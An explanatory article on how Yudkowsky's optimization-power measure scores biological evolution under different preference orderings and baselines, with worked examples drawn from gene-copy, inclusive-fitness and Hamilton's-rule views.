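# What evolution is said to optimize, and how the answer changes its measured optimization power

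## How optimization power is measured and why it needs a preference ordering

Optimization power measures how strongly a process has pushed the world toward a particular kind of outcome. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the measure in *Optimization* (2008). It compares what happened with what would probably have happened if nothing had been pushing. A chess program that beats strong players scores high because random legal moves almost never beat them. The score is measured in bits, and computing it requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. The ranking is obvious for a chess player but not for biological evolution. People have read evolution as maximizing copies of genes, the reproductive success of organisms and their relatives, complexity, or the rate at which living things turn usable energy into waste heat, and some deny that it maximizes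 anything. The same history of life can get a different score under each reading.

The question arose because Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) based a definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", on the measure, and arguments about AI have used that definition since. In those arguments, evolution is the standard example of an optimizer without a mind.

Natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and individuals with certain inherited traits leave more offspring than those without them. Most of what offspring inherit is in the genome, an organism's full set of genetic material. A gene is a stretch of the genome, and many genes come in alternative versions, called gene variants or alleles. When a variant causes its carriers to leave more offspring, it makes up a larger share of the next generation's gene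 pool. Mutation supplies new variants, and over enough generations selection can build an eye or a wing. Variants also become more or less common by chance rather than selection, which biologists call genetic drift.

### The formula and its two inputs

Yudkowsky started with the example of a Toyota Corolla. Its roughly 10²⁹ atoms could be arranged in an unimaginable number of ways, hardly any of which are cars, and most of those cars would serve a driver worse than the Corolla does. He proposed measuring how small the set of arrangements at least as good as the Corolla is, from a driver's point of view. The Corolla counts as optimized even though better cars are possible, because their existence barely changes the score.

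In symbols, let x be the outcome that the process reached, and let p(y) be the probability of an outcome y on the assumption that no optimization takes place. Then

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), with the sum running over every outcome y that ranks at least as high as x (x included).

Each halving of the sum adds one bit. A result with a one-in-a-million chance of being equalled or bettered earns about 20 bits.

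Measuring optimization power requires two inputs. One is the baseline, the probabilities p(y). In *Optimization*, the baseline is little more than a count of the possible states, all treated as equally likely. *Measuring Optimization Power* defines it more generally as the probabilities that describe the unoptimized case, which need not be equal.

The other input is the preference ordering. It must rank any two outcomes relative to each other, with ties allowed, and it must be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Alex Altair, 2023) gives the example of three coin flips, which have eight equally likely results, with more heads counting as better. Three heads scores 3 bits, while two heads scores only 1 bit because four of the eight results have at least two heads.

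Yudkowsky wrote of the process's "implicit or explicit preference ordering", and evolution's ordering is implicit. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* he said that natural selection "prefers more efficient replicators", but added that neither evolution nor human beings have consistent utility functions, so calling them optimization processes is an approximation. He also knew that the approximation fails when allele A can outcompete B, B can outcompete C, and C can outcompete A. A population that goes through this cycle is not moving up any preference ordering, so *Optimization* does not count the cycling as optimization. For minds whose preferences are unknown, he suggested inferring the preferences from part of the evidence and checking that the inferred goals shorten the description of the rest.

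Altair drops the word "preference" because it suggests an agent that has the ranking in mind. A probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater moves up an ordering in which lower positions rank higher, but it has no mind. He notes that evolution has no target written down anywhere. Because the measure doesn't require an agent, it applies very broadly. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes a gas that starts out neatly sorted in a container and then mixes. If its states are ranked by entropy, roughly their disorder, the gas is optimizing, though no part of it is the optimizer. The same post treats evolution as another system of this sort. So one can measure evolution's optimization power without finding an optimizer, but the measurement still requires an ordering.

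### One outcome, four scores

Take a population that could end up in any of eight ways, outcomes A to H, and let the baseline make all eight equally likely. The population ends up at A. Now rank the eight outcomes in four ways:

- by gene copies, meaning how many copies of a given gene variant exist at the end;
- by inclusive fitness, an organism's own reproduction without the help of others plus its effects on others' reproduction, weighted by relatedness;
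- by dissipation, the rate at which the living system turns usable energy into waste heat;
- by complexity, left vague for the moment.

Suppose A comes first, second, fourth and eighth in these rankings. These invented ranks are enough to apply the formula, though real biological ranks might not differ so neatly. The last column of the table uses a second baseline, in which A has probability one half and the other seven outcomes share the remainder equally.

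| Ordering | Rank of A | Outcomes at least as high as A | Score, all outcomes equally likely | Score, A has probability ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene copies | 1st | 1 of 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Inclusive fitness | 2nd | 2 of 8 | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Dissipation | 4th | 4 of 8 | 1 bit | 0.49 bits |
| Complexity | 8th | 8 of 8 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Every row of the table describes the same organisms, genes and events leading to A, but the scores in the equal-likelihood column differ. Someone who takes evolution to be multiplying gene copies will report that it hit a one-in-eight target, while someone who takes it to be building complexity will report the worst available result. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and no further observation of this population would settle which score is right.

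Zero on this scale marks the worst outcome, not an average one, so low scores are easy to misread. A population that landed on one of the eight outcomes at random would score about 1.09 bits on average under any of the four orderings, so the 1 bit for dissipation is about what chance would produce. Altair was also uneasy about this feature, and suggested that the useful quantity is the difference in bits between an earlier state and a later one, which he calls relative optimization. This fixes the zero point, but the result still depends on the ordering, if anything more strongly. If the population starts at outcome B, which ranks fourth by gene copies and second by complexity, and moves to A, it gains 2 bits by gene copies but loses 2 by complexity, so the ordering affects the sign of the answer as well as its size.

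Measured optimization power also depends on how many distinctions the ordering makes. Suppose the gene-copy ordering distinguished only between outcomes where the variant survives and outcomes where it dies out, and the variant survives in four of the eight. Then A would tie with three others at the top and score 1 bit instead of 3, even though both orderings are in some sense about gene copies.

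### What the baseline does

Across the first row, the gene-copy ordering stays the same and only the estimate of what would have happened anyway changes. A is still the best outcome, and the population still reaches it, but the chance of an outcome at least as good as A rises to one half, so the score falls from 3 bits to 1.

Genetic drift is a real case with the same numbers. A variant that doesn't affect reproduction can still take over a whole population by drift, and a textbook result says that its chance of doing so equals its current share of the population. Suppose the top outcome is a complete takeover by one variant, and the baseline is drift alone. A takeover then counts as 3 bits of optimization if the variant starts with one eighth of the population, but only 1 bit if it starts with half.

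Drift is a natural baseline for evolution, since it is roughly what remains when one removes selection but keeps inheritance. One could instead follow the Corolla example and use random arrangements of atoms. Any living population would then get an astronomical score, mostly for being alive and hardly at all for the particular variant that won. Creationists use a figure of this kind when they argue that shaken atoms would never fall together into a rabbit. Yudkowsky accepts the improbability but says the argument leaves out natural selection, which keeps chance mutations by a process that isn't chance, and so produces what the baseline makes improbable. The figure depends on the baseline as well as on the rabbit.

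The baseline sets the maximum score, and the ordering determines where between zero and that maximum the score falls. Outcome A always belongs to the set of outcomes at least as good as A, so the sum in the formula can never be smaller than A's own baseline probability. The score therefore can't exceed −log₂ p(A), whatever the ordering. This maximum is 3 bits under the equal baseline and 1 bit under the tilted one. Someone who writes the ordering after seeing the outcome can always get the maximum score by ranking A alone at the top.

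Some people think the baseline is the main problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) assumes a "default distribution" describing what happens if an agent doesn't act, or takes some default action. In the comments, one reader replied that finding this distribution is "the entire problem, basically". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but anyone who can say how much easier has already measured most of what they set out to measure. Another reader worried that the score shrinks as knowledge grows, because someone who understands a process completely is never surprised by it, so nothing would count as an optimizer for them.

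The same discussion produced a decent answer to the second worry. The baseline is what one would expect if no optimization were going on, which can differ from what one believes all things considered. A biologist who fully expects selection to favour a variant can still work out what drift alone would have done. The first worry seems harder to answer. Drift gives a definite baseline for a single variant in a population of known size, but for the whole history of life it is unclear what "the same Earth, minus selection" would contain. Altair more or less concedes the general point when he writes that there is no always-clear, objective way to measure optimization, and that the result is relative to what one cares about measuring against.

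### Ranks, amounts and the 2023 result

The formula uses an outcome's rank, but not how far ahead of the others it is. Suppose outcome A leaves 800 copies of the gene variant, and the other seven outcomes leave 700, 600 and so on down to 100. A scores 3 bits. It would still score 3 bits if the other seven each left 100 copies, even though its lead over the runner-up would grow from 100 copies to 700.

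Whether the measure needs more than a ranking of outcomes depends on what it is used for. Altair thinks ranks are enough. In his view, an agent needs amounts to choose between gambles, such as a 30% chance of one thing and a 40% chance of another. Natural selection makes no such choices; mutations arise, and some of their carriers die. But *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that most processes worth measuring have uncertain results. Suppose one process reaches the best outcome half the time and the third-best half the time, while another reaches the second-best 90% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. The ordering alone doesn't determine which did better. If there are eight equally likely outcomes, the first process averages 2.2 bits and the second 1.9. But averaging treats bits as amounts of value, and the spacing between them comes from the baseline, not from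 how much better one outcome is than another. Evolution has this problem even though it doesn't choose between gambles, because replicate populations often reach different outcomes.

The obvious remedy is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number and so shows how much better one is than another. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory, choices between gambles determine these numbers only up to a choice of unit and zero, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A score that depends on that choice is therefore suspect.

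MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to build a utility version of Yudkowsky's formula that respects this. They measure each outcome's utility from the worst outcome upward, calculate the total expected under the baseline, and find the fraction of it that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. They observed that the result depends heavily on the worst outcome. Adding an imaginary disaster with enormous negative utility and no chance of happening can make the score arbitrarily low. The measure also behaves oddly on the eight outcomes. When A leaves 800 copies and every rival leaves 100, A has all of the utility above the minimum, so the fraction is one and A scores zero even though it is the best outcome by a wide margin.

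In a sequel that August the two authors stopped adjusting formulas and wrote down what any utility-based score ought to satisfy. The score compares two probability distributions over outcomes, the baseline and the one that the process in fact produces. Their first six requirements are these:

1. The score varies continuously with the baseline, the achieved distribution and the utilities.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves it unchanged.
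3. So does adding a constant to all of them.
4. It is zero when expected utility is the same as under the baseline.
5. It is higher whenever the process achieves higher expected utility.
6. If a process follows one course with some probability and another course otherwise, its score is the average of the two courses' scores, weighted in the same way.

None of these looks unreasonable, but together they allow only scores that take the expected utility the process achieves, subtract the baseline's expected utility, and divide by some choice of unit. The simplest such score uses the difference in utility between two fixed reference outcomes as the unit.

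This measure can be applied to the gene counts, with A and the 100-copy outcome H as the reference pair. When the counts run evenly from 800 down to 100, the baseline average is 450 and A's score is 350/700, or 0.5. When all the rivals leave 100 copies, the baseline average is 187.5 and the score is 0.875. The score now reflects how far A stands above the rest, but it is no longer tied to improbability. There is no logarithm, and a score of 0.5 doesn't show how often an unguided process would do as well. A different reference pair would also have given a different score.

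The six requirements are consistent with one another, so it is a little strong to call this an impossibility result, as people sometimes do. Together they conflict with a seventh, deliberately informal requirement that the score be interesting and not weird, which the authors took to rule out merely restating expected utility. They called their proof only moderately strong evidence against finding such a score, because a cleverer choice of unit, depending on the baseline and the utilities, might still be useful.

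Yudkowsky's original measure satisfies requirements 2, 3 and 6 and fails the rest. It fails continuity because of ties. If the runner-up in the gene-copy ordering goes from 799 copies to 800 and ties with A, A's score drops from 3 bits to 2. The failure of requirement 5 matters more, because it means the measure rewards rare successes more than a utility-maximizer would. For example, with three equally likely outcomes whose utilities are 0, 3 and 4, a process that always gets the middle one has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A process that gets the best half the time and the worst half the time scores 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is only 2.

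One option is to drop requirement 6. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agency, suggested scoring a process by the smallest change to the baseline distribution that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. Changes that don't improve expected utility therefore add nothing to the score. With a corresponding rule for losses, his proposal satisfies the other five requirements. It still requires a baseline, and it requires a utility function, whereas the original measure required only a ranking.

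For evolution, requirement 3 is the most open to question. A mind's utilities have no natural zero, but a count of gene copies does, because zero copies means the variant is extinct. Someone who is sure that evolution maximizes gene copies could reasonably reject the requirement and look for a score that uses this zero. The 2023 result would not apply to such a score, but the score would require a stronger claim about evolution than a ranking does. It would have to specify whether a rise from 100 copies to 200 counts as the same achievement as a rise from 700 to 800, which a ranking can leave open.

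Later formal work has kept both inputs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a system by how well a known utility function predicts its behaviour, compared with random chance. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) instead makes power an input. It defines an optimizer as a rule that takes an amount of optimizing power, a target function that assigns values to states of the world, and an initial probability distribution, and returns a new distribution. At zero power the distribution is unchanged, and as power grows without limit the probability concentrates on the states with the highest value. In one version, the rule multiplies each state's probability by e^(kg), where k is the power and g the state's value, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For the eight equally likely outcomes, increasing the power makes A more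 likely if the target is gene copies, but pushes A's probability toward zero if the target is complexity.

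## The view that evolution optimizes gene copies

The best-known answer is that evolution maximizes copies of genes. The British biologist Richard Dawkins argued for this view in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he described bodies as machines that preserve the genes inside them. In the chapter *God's Utility Function* of *River Out of Eden* (1995), he imagined that a divine engineer had made living things, asked what the results showed the engineer was maximizing, and answered "DNA survival".

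### Dawkins's argument from design

Dawkins's method is reverse engineering. An engineer who finds an unfamiliar object assumes that somebody built it for a purpose, and asks what it would be good at. A slide rule can spread butter, but spreading butter doesn't require its sliding middle part or precise logarithmic scales, so multiplication is a better guess at its purpose. Dawkins borrows the term "utility function" from economics for whatever the designer is maximizing.

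A cheetah's teeth, claws and leg muscles seem designed to kill gazelles, while a gazelle's body seems designed to escape cheetahs and starve them. Both designs would make sense as the work of one engineer if the goal was to maximize DNA survival, because catching gazelles helps cheetahs pass on their DNA and escaping helps gazelles pass on theirs.

Cases that look like bad design are stronger evidence for this view. Forest trees would get the same sunlight with much less wood if they all stayed short, but then any tree that grew slightly taller would have an advantage. Male songbirds spend dangerous amounts of time and energy singing, and Dawkins reports a wren researcher's claim that one bird sang itself to death. Even the ordinary balance of males and females is wasteful. In one population of elephant seals, 4% of the males accounted for 88% of the copulations, while the rest still ate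 their share of the food.

The geneticist Ronald Fisher explained why the sexes tend to be equally common. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation leave as many offspring in total as the females do. If males are scarce, the average male leaves more offspring than the average female, and parents that tend to produce sons have more grandchildren. That advantage lasts until the sexes are equally common, even if a different ratio would be better for the species.

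These examples are good evidence that evolution doesn't maximize the welfare of the species or the efficient use of resources. They are weaker evidence that it maximizes copies of genes rather than the reproduction of organisms. A wren that attracts mates increases both its own reproduction and the number of copies of its genes, and Dawkins treats "selection favours the fittest individuals" and "selection favours the genes that replicate" as equivalent. Tyler gave a different answer in an essay also called *God's Utility Function*, which put entropy production in place of DNA survival.

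### Why genes rather than bodies

Dawkins prefers genes because they last. In a sexual species each body carries a combination of genes that has never existed before and won't recur. A child inherits half of a parent's genes and a grandchild about a quarter. Whole chromosomes don't last either, because matching chromosomes swap pieces when an organism makes eggs or sperm.

Short pieces of chromosome last longer than long ones. Suppose each chromosome breaks and swaps at one random point per generation. A piece half as long as the chromosome then has a 50% chance of being split each generation, and lasts two generations on average. A piece 1% as long as the chromosome lasts about a hundred. The physical molecule may exist for only a few months, but its sequence persists through copies. Dawkins therefore defined a gene as a piece of chromosome short enough to last for many generations. He admitted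 that this definition made it hard for him to be wrong about genes being the units that persist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) treats what benefits from selection in the long run and what selection acts on directly as separate questions. When fast deer escape predators and slow ones don't, selection acts on whole deer. Dawkins could accept this, since he calls the deer "vehicles" and reserves "replicators" for the things that get copied. His claim is about the beneficiary, which he requires to start a causal chain as well as survive. The entry notes that one could also name whole lineages as the long-term beneficiaries, but reports finding nobody who does.

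Optimization power requires a ranking of outcomes, but not a beneficiary. The persistence of gene variants is useful in practice, because a biologist could still count their copies a thousand generations from now, when none of today's bodies will be left to rank.

### Number, share and survival

"More gene copies" can mean at least three rankings of outcomes: by the absolute number of copies of a variant, by the variant's share of the population, or by how long the variant lasts. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a forum post that compares evolution with the training of AI systems, uses the first when it gives "gene replication count" as an example of evolution's utility function. The third is the most literal reading of "DNA survival".

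In a population of constant size, the number of copies of a gene variant and the variant's share always rise and fall together. When the population shrinks, the share can rise while the number falls, and Yudkowsky's *Evolving to Extinction* (2007) describes how that could happen. Its example is a variant on the Y chromosome, the sex chromosome that fathers pass to sons. The variant makes its carriers father only sons, who all inherit it. A carrier therefore passes on twice as many copies of his Y chromosome as a normal male with the same number of offspring, half of whom are sons.

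The table follows such a variant in a population that starts with 1,000 females and 1,000 males, of whom 100 carry it. It assumes that mating is random and that every female raises two offspring.

| Generation | Females | Males carrying the variant | Variant's share of Y chromosomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 736 | 327 | 31% |
| 4 | 270 | 480 | 64% |
| 6 | 21 | 152 | 88% |
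| 7 | 3 | 37 | 93% |

One generation later, about five males and no females are left, and the population dies out. The variant's share rises throughout. Its number of copies rises until generation 4 and then collapses, because too few females are left to bear sons. It survives for about eight generations, far fewer than it could have if it had spread more slowly or not at all.

The three orderings give this history different scores. Suppose three outcomes were equally likely: the variant disappears at once, it spreads and destroys the population, or it stays in a tenth of the males of a healthy population. The second outcome happens. Ranking outcomes by the variant's share of the last living generation, up to generation 20, makes this the best of the three, with a score of 1.58 bits. Ranking by the number of copies at generation 20 ties it for worst, at zero copies, with a score of 0 bits.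 Ranking by survival time puts it second, with a score of 0.58 bits. The share ordering has to use the last living generation because a variant has no share of a population that no longer exists.

Of the three, share best describes what selection does within a population. Yudkowsky's clearest illustration is an imaginary gene that makes its carrier die to save the whole species. The rescue benefits rival variants as much as the gene itself, but only the gene's carriers die, so its share falls. If the species needs such rescues regularly, it loses the gene and then dies out. Selection cannot stop a variant from spreading now to prevent ruin later.

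Survival looks like the right answer mainly in hindsight, because every gene that biologists can sample today belongs to a line that hasn't died out. That includes genes whose spread made extinction more likely. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether anyone has observed a disease evolving to extinction, but he thinks it has probably happened many times.

### Scoring a single takeover

In a population of 10,000 diploid organisms, which carry two copies of every gene, a new gene variant produced by a mutation starts as 1 copy out of 20,000. If no further mutations occur, the variant eventually either replaces all other variants of that gene, which biologists call fixation, or disappears.

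If the new variant takes over, that is the best possible outcome when outcomes are ranked by the new variant's share. The probability of this happening under drift alone is the variant's starting share, 1 in 20,000, so the outcome scores −log₂(1/20,000), or about 14.3 bits. The same outcome is the worst possible, and scores 0, when outcomes are ranked by the displaced variant's share.

If the mutation had disappeared instead, it would have scored 0 by its own ordering. The old variant would have had its best outcome but scored only about 0.00007 bits, because drift produces that outcome 19,999 times in 20,000. Common variants therefore score almost nothing by staying common.

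The 14.3 bits also depend heavily on population size. The same takeover would score 7.6 bits in a population of 100 organisms and 20.9 bits in a population of a million, regardless of how useful the mutation was. Even a mutation with no effect scores 14.3 bits on the rare occasions when it takes over by luck.

Average scores separate selection from luck better than single cases do. Under drift alone, a new mutation in the population of 10,000 scores less than a thousandth of a bit on average by its own ordering. If the mutation raises its carriers' reproduction by 1%, a standard approximation gives it about a 2% chance of taking over, and its average score rises to nearly 0.3 bits. This is much higher than under drift but still far below 14.3 bits, because chance eliminates most helpful mutations while they are rare.

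All of these are scores for one variant. Outcomes are ordered differently for each variant, and in opposite ways for variants competing for the same place on the chromosome. Dawkins's more careful wording reflects this. He says that evolution maximizes the survival of "the DNA responsible for the feature" one is trying to explain. A different feature can mean different DNA, and so a different ordering. Reading "DNA survival" as the total amount of DNA would avoid the conflict, but the measure would then fail to detect the takeover. The population has 20,000 copies of the gene whichever variant wins, so all outcomes tie and the takeover scores 0.

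Adding up the variants' scores to get a score for evolution as a whole measures how surprising the outcome was, rather than progress up an ordering. For the two rivals, the sum is 14.3 bits if the new variant takes over and 0.00007 bits if it disappears. Each sum is minus the logarithm of that outcome's baseline probability, so any sufficiently unlikely accident would get a high score.

Adding scores for genes in different places on the chromosomes causes another problem, because neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together. Suppose two new mutations arise side by side on the same chromosome and recombination never separates them. If both take over the population, their scores add up to 28.6 bits. But neither can take over without the other, and drift would make the pair take over once in 20,000 times, so the event is worth 14.3 bits.

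Using joint probabilities would fix the double counting, but it wouldn't settle how to rank an outcome in which one gene gains and another loses. That ranking depends on how much each gene's success matters, which "evolution multiplies gene copies" doesn't specify.

### Genes that spread at their carriers' expense

The choice between gene copies and the reproduction of organisms matters more because a gene can spread without helping its carriers, as in meiotic drive. An organism with two different variants of a gene normally passes each to half its offspring. A driving variant gets into more than half, for example because sperm that carry it disable sperm that don't. It can spread even if it harms the organisms that carry it. Yudkowsky's all-male litters are an extreme version.

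The standard example in mammals is the t haplotype of house mice, a block of genetic variants that mice inherit together. It sits on a non-sex chromosome, and males with one copy pass it to most of their offspring, both sons and daughters. Many mice with two copies die before birth, and the males that survive are usually sterile.

In a simplified model with invented numbers, males with one copy of such a variant pass it to 90% of their offspring, females with one copy pass it to the usual 50%, and every embryo with two copies dies. The variant starts rare and spreads until it makes up one third of all copies of the gene among adults. At that point, two thirds of adults carry it, and a fifth of embryos die in every generation.

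The variant's spread counts as strong optimization if outcomes are ranked by how common the variant is. If it began as a single copy among 20,000, its chance of ever reaching a share of one third by drift alone was about 3 in 20,000, so reaching that share scores about 12.7 bits. If outcomes are ranked by how many embryos survive, the same spread counts as damage, because the population has moved steadily down the ranking.

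*Evolving to Extinction* adds the case of transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to other places in the genome. One human transposon, the Alu sequence, occurs between 300,000 and a million times in a single genome. Transposons mostly cause harmful mutations, but by number of copies they are among the most successful DNA. The share ordering is hard to apply to them, because a transposon that copies itself to a new place hasn't displaced a rival variant there, and it is unclear what total its share should be measured against.

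Driving genes are the best evidence that gene copies and organisms' reproduction are different targets, and that selection sometimes increases gene copies even when this reduces organisms' reproduction. Most genes, however, cannot get into more than their usual share of eggs or sperm, so they spread mainly by helping their carriers or their carriers' relatives reproduce. Yudkowsky also mentions a speculation that selection between groups of mice keeps the driving gene rarer than its advantage would suggest, because groups where it becomes common die out.

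### The gene's own inclusive fitness

In *A formal theory of the selfish gene* (2011), the biologists Andy Gardner and John Welch tried to state precisely what a gene would maximize if it were an agent. They were defending the gene's-eye view against critics who thought it was only a metaphor, but their answer differed from Dawkins's.

Their model has a fixed number of gene positions, the places in a population's bodies where a piece of genetic material can sit. A gene's fitness is the number of positions in the next generation that get their material from it. To follow one variant, they give its copies the value 1 and all other genes the value 0, so the average value g across the population is the variant's share. The change in that share due to selection, averaged over chance, is then

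expected change = cov(w, g),

where w is a gene's expected fitness and cov is the covariance, which is positive when genes with the variant tend to have higher fitness. The model leaves out mutation, and the averaging removes drift. Because the number of positions never changes, number and share can't separate as they did in the dying population.

On the gene-copy view, meiotic drive is a form of selection because a driving gene gains extra copies. Traditional models count organisms' offspring and attribute drive to imperfect transmission instead. So whether the spread of a driving gene is part of the optimizing process or a disturbance to it depends on whether fitness is assigned to genes or to organisms.

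Gardner and Welch then compare this equation with a maximization problem, in which an agent has a set of strategies and a function that scores them. The agent is the gene at one position, and its strategies are the effects that the available variants would have. If every gene already uses the best available strategy, selection changes nothing and no newly introduced variant can spread by selection. If all use equally poor strategies, selection again changes nothing, but a better variant could spread if a mutation produced it. These correspondences justify describing genes as maximizers, but they don't imply that genes reach the maximum.

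When genes don't affect one another's fitness, the function to maximize is the gene's expected fitness. Genes usually do affect one another's fitness, and the function is then the gene's inclusive fitness. This is a baseline of 1, plus the gene's effect on its own copying, plus its effects on the copying of other genes, each weighted by relatedness. Relatedness here is a statistical measure of how well the gene's value predicts the other gene's value.

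For example, suppose a gene can either do nothing or help another gene, and that helping reduces its own copies by 0.1 and increases the other gene's by 0.3. If relatedness is 0.5, helping has an inclusive fitness of 1 − 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.05, against 1 for doing nothing, so selection favours helping. Hamilton's rule applies the same arithmetic to helpful behaviour between organisms. Suppose also that the baseline makes the two strategies equally likely. A gene that helps then scores 1 bit if the strategies are ranked by inclusive fitness, but 0 bits if they are ranked by the gene's effect on its own copying.

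Gardner and Welch conclude that genes can be altruistic or spiteful as well as selfish, and that Dawkins failed to reduce the altruism of organisms to the selfishness of something smaller. Part of the disagreement is about what a gene is. In 1976 Dawkins described it as an agent made up of all the copies of a variant, so help from one copy to another counted as self-interest. Gardner and Welch instead treat a single physical piece of DNA as the agent. They argue that a variant is better understood as a strategy that such a piece might use, because a variant's effects are already fixed, which leaves it no choice to make.

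Observing gene frequencies can't settle this dispute. In their model, g has the same covariance with fitness as with inclusive fitness, so both descriptions predict the same change from selection in every variant's share. But when used as a score, a variant's share ranks states of the whole population, as the formula for optimization power requires, while inclusive fitness ranks one gene's strategies given what all the other genes are doing. That second ranking can change as the population changes.

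This view also leaves a separate maximizer at every gene position. Gardner and Welch suggest that many of them can be combined, because genes with the same pattern of inheritance all correspond to the same maximization problem, in which the organism is the agent.

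## The view that evolution optimizes inclusive fitness

Many biologists who study behaviour treat organisms as if they were designed to maximize their inclusive fitness. The British biologist William Hamilton (1964) introduced this quantity in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* to explain why animals sometimes help others to their own disadvantage. Earlier mathematical models could explain parental care but little other self-sacrifice. Hamilton pointed out that an animal's full sibling is just as likely as its offspring to carry a copy of any given gene. A gene that makes its carriers feed their siblings can therefore spread for the same reason as one that makes them feed their young.

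### Hamilton's definition and rule

Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness starts with the number of offspring that an organism raises to adulthood. It subtracts any that the organism owes to others' help and adds back any that it lost through their harm. It then adds the organism's own effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by the neighbour's relatedness to it. Relatedness is 1 for a clone, 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling, 1/8 for a cousin, and zero where the relationship is negligible.

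Suppose an animal raises four offspring, one of them only because its brother helped. It also feeds its sister, who raises three more offspring than she otherwise would, but without spending that time it would have raised a fifth of its own. Its inclusive fitness is 4 − 1 + ½ × 3 = 4.5. If it had ignored its sister, its inclusive fitness would have been 5 − 1 = 4.

Hamilton's rule gives the difference directly. Selection favours a helpful act if

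rb > c,

where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. For the sister, ½ × 3 − 1 = ½, so a gene for helping her gains even though the helper loses an offspring. The same help to a cousin would change inclusive fitness by ⅛ × 3 − 1 = −⅝.

The weights come from splitting each effect into two parts. When an animal helps a sibling, half of the benefit goes to copies of its own genes that both inherited from their parents. The other half goes to genes in whatever proportions the population already has them, so it adds offspring without changing how common each variant is. Hamilton called this second part the "diluting effect". It can slow selection but can't reverse it.

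### Ranking actions and ranking populations

Inclusive fitness ranks actions rather than states of the population, for organisms as for genes. In the table, an animal can help one other animal or nobody. Helping always leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more.

| Action | Change in own offspring | Change in inclusive fitness | Change in everyone's offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
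| Help nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help a sibling | −1 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Help a cousin | −1 | −0.625 | +2 |
| Help a stranger | −1 | −1 | +2 |

If the baseline makes the four actions equally likely, an animal that helps its sibling scores 2 bits when the actions are ranked by inclusive fitness. It scores 0 bits when they are ranked by the animal's own offspring, because all three kinds of help tie for last. It scores 0.42 bits when they are ranked by everyone's offspring, because the three tie for first.

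An animal's inclusive fitness includes the effect of feeding its sister but not of being fed by its brother, because the animal controls only the former. To extend the measure to a population, Hamilton averaged inclusive fitness over all the organisms alive. He proved that under his model this average always rises if organisms only benefit their neighbours. If they can also harm them, he could show only that gene frequencies change in a direction that raises the average, but they may change too far and leave it lower than before.

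### The organism as a maximizer

In *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, Alan Grafen (2006) set out to prove what many biologists already assumed, that selection tends to produce organisms that act as if maximizing inclusive fitness. He started from the covariance equation for gene-frequency change, which Gardner and Welch later used for single genes. In his model, an organism's reproduction is a baseline of 1 plus the effects of everyone's actions on it. He regrouped these effects, crediting each to the organism that caused it instead of the one that received it. The regrouping leaves a remainder, which becomes negligible when the effects are weighted by relatedness. The change in gene frequency then depends on how genes covary with inclusive fitness.

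The other half of the argument describes an imaginary decision-maker that knows the odds it faces, updates them correctly when it learns something, and picks the available behaviour with the highest average inclusive fitness. Grafen linked the two halves by proving that selection always changes gene frequencies in the direction of higher inclusive fitness. He also proved that when a population is at an equilibrium where no feasible mutation can spread, each organism acts as the decision-maker would.

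Grafen's model is the most rigorous version of the claim that evolution optimizes inclusive fitness, but its conditions are strict. The effects of different actions on one organism must add up. Each effect must depend only on the actor, and not, for example, on how well the recipient can use the help. All organisms must face the same set of problems, and the payoff from a behaviour can't depend on how common the behaviour is. Grafen himself says that additivity is not realistic in general, and that the quantity maximized in his model is not the population's mean fitness.

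The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, defends inclusive fitness without relying on those links. He distinguishes two uses biologists have for a concept of fitness. The first is to predict how gene frequencies will change over the next few generations. The second is to judge whether a new mutation has improved the organism, using a criterion that stays stable over the much longer time selection takes to build a complex trait. The growth rate of a genotype works well for the first use but is no use for the second, because it isn't a property of an individual organism.

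Birch imagines selection refining a social strategy in three stages. Mutations first increase what the organism gains for itself, then increase what it gives to relatives, and finally reduce how much of its own reproduction it loses by giving. The organism's own reproduction fails as a criterion of improvement in the second stage, when selection favours mutations that reduce it, and the relatives' reproduction fails in the other two. Inclusive fitness works in all three stages, provided that each mutation changes the strategy only slightly.

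That is a good reason to prefer inclusive fitness to its rivals as an ordering, but it doesn't show that real organisms rank high on it. Birch argues that how close organisms get to the optimum is an empirical question that no theorem can settle. Grafen's proofs assume no mutation, so they describe a world in which complex adaptations could never accumulate. They would also hold in a world where interactions between genes kept blocking improvement.

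### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose unrelated organisms meet in random pairs. Each has a basic fitness of 1 and can either cooperate, which lowers its own fitness by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, or defect, which changes neither. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because an organism gets 1 more by defecting whatever its partner does, yet both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

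If a share p of the population cooperates, mean fitness is 1 + 2p. As defection spreads, mean fitness falls from 3 to 1, the lowest value any mixture of the two types can have. When populations are ordered by mean fitness, every possible population ranks at least as high as the one selection produced, so evolution scores 0 bits whatever the baseline.

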